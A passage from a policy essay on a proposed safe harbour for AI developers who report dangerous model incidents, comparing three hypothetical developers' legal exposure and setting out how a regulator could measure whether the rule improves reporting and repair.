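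Cedar has the best paperwork of the three. It has published a safety framework, passed its annual audit and filed every routine report on time. Its engineer emails the executives about the result on 1 June, but none of them opens the message. Cedar reports nothing, and an attacker uses its model on 20 June.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for the omitted test | Waived | Stands | Stands |
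| Punitive damages | Barred | Possible | Possible |
| Written evidence | Residents can use the test logs but not the report | Residents can use both | Residents can use the engineer's email |
| Compensation | Residents can claim | Residents can claim | Residents can claim |

Alder did everything the rule required after 1 June, but it may still owe the residents compensation, because the omitted test could be evidence of carelessness. Some developers will consider that too little protection and will not disclose risks. Protecting Alder further would reduce the residents' compensation, unless a legislature created a fund to pay them.

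Small changes in the wording would reverse these results. Suppose the water plant's staff had traced the attack to Alder's model on 3 June but told nobody. Alder would keep its protection because the exclusion applies only if the developer "knew" that a victim had found the danger. Without that word, Alder would lose all protection because of a discovery it could not have known about.

Birch would win if the duty to act required it only to "submit a plan to reduce the danger" within 30 days. The safe harbour could have protected it on 20 June, while the attacker was using the unchanged model, as long as it submitted a plan by 4 July.

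For Cedar, the important words are "an employee or contractor first having the evidence". If the deadline ran from when "the developer concludes" that the model is dangerous, the executives could open the email on 21 June, reach their conclusion, withdraw the model and report the next day. They would meet every deadline unless they knew that the victims had traced the attack. The exclusion for recklessness might not apply either, since they had not read about the risk.

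Cedar would do even better under a rule that protected any developer with a current audit. Khan raises this problem with OpenAI's framework, which rejects "blanket safe harbors" but leaves unclear whether compliance would protect a developer or merely count as evidence of care. If the audit were only evidence, the residents could use the email to rebut it.

### How a regulator would know whether the rule works

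Suppose developers send the regulator 40 incident reports in the year before the rule takes effect and 80 in the year after. The rule may have made them more candid, or they may have had more incidents, released more models or started reporting trivial ones. Recent inspections can also raise the number, as Toffel and Short found with the EPA's policy.

A better measure is the share of known incidents that the regulator first heard about from the developer. Suppose developers reported 40 incidents in the first year and 80 in the second, while the regulator learned of another 10 and then 60 from victims, journalists and employees. The developers' share fell from 80% to 57%, although their reports doubled. The regulator should calculate the share separately for serious incidents, so that reports of paperwork errors don't hide a failure to report dangerous incidents.

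The regulator needs a second source to make this comparison. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. The regulator can also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate roughly how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose developers report 60 incidents and users report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. Developers have reported half of the incidents that users reported. If they also reported half of all incidents, the total is 120, and 40 are on neither list. The real total is probably higher, because obvious incidents are likely to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither.

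The time a developer takes to remove a danger should be measured from when its staff first had the evidence. Otherwise a company that studied a result for 60 days, reported it and fixed the problem two days later would look faster than one that reported at once and took a week to fix it. The regulator should publish the slowest cases as well as the average, and count a danger as removed only after an independent test confirms it. If the average time fell, that would be good evidence that the duty to act works, unless developers had begun to report only easy problems.

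Repeat events show whether repairs last. If a developer blocks the water-plant ability in June and users get around the block in September, the regulator should record a repeat with the same cause. A rise in repeats may reflect better monitoring, so the regulator should ask outside testers to retest a random sample of old repairs. If the share that fails falls over time, repairs are improving, however closely developers monitor their models.

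The hardest part is comparing the harm caused by developers that use the safe harbour with the harm caused by those that don't, because careful companies may be more likely to use it and their models might cause less harm anyway. Matching similar companies, as Toffel and Short did, won't work with only five frontier developers, and disasters are too rare to compare. The regulator could instead compare near misses and failed safeguards at each developer before and after it first used the safe harbour, adjusting for how widely its models are used, though one bad incident could still change the result.

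Regulators have often neglected to collect such evidence. Toffel and Short noted in 2007 that the EPA had evaluated its Audit Policy only once, by surveying participants and state regulators, most of whom were satisfied. They also cited a 2004 government finding that, nearly 30 years after their aviation reporting system began, neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme to measure how well it worked. An AI regulator should start counting incidents from all sources at least a year before the safe harbour takes effect, because it cannot reconstruct that baseline later.

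Outsiders should be able to check the results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses incident reporting partly by whether it covers near misses and whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents. The regulator could publish each case without naming the developer, giving the type of danger, whether the developer or someone else reported it first, and how long the repair took. Legislators could use those records to decide whether to renew the specimen rule after five years. If developers were still reporting mainly what others had already found, and were fixing dangers no faster than before, there would be little reason to keep waiving their fines.
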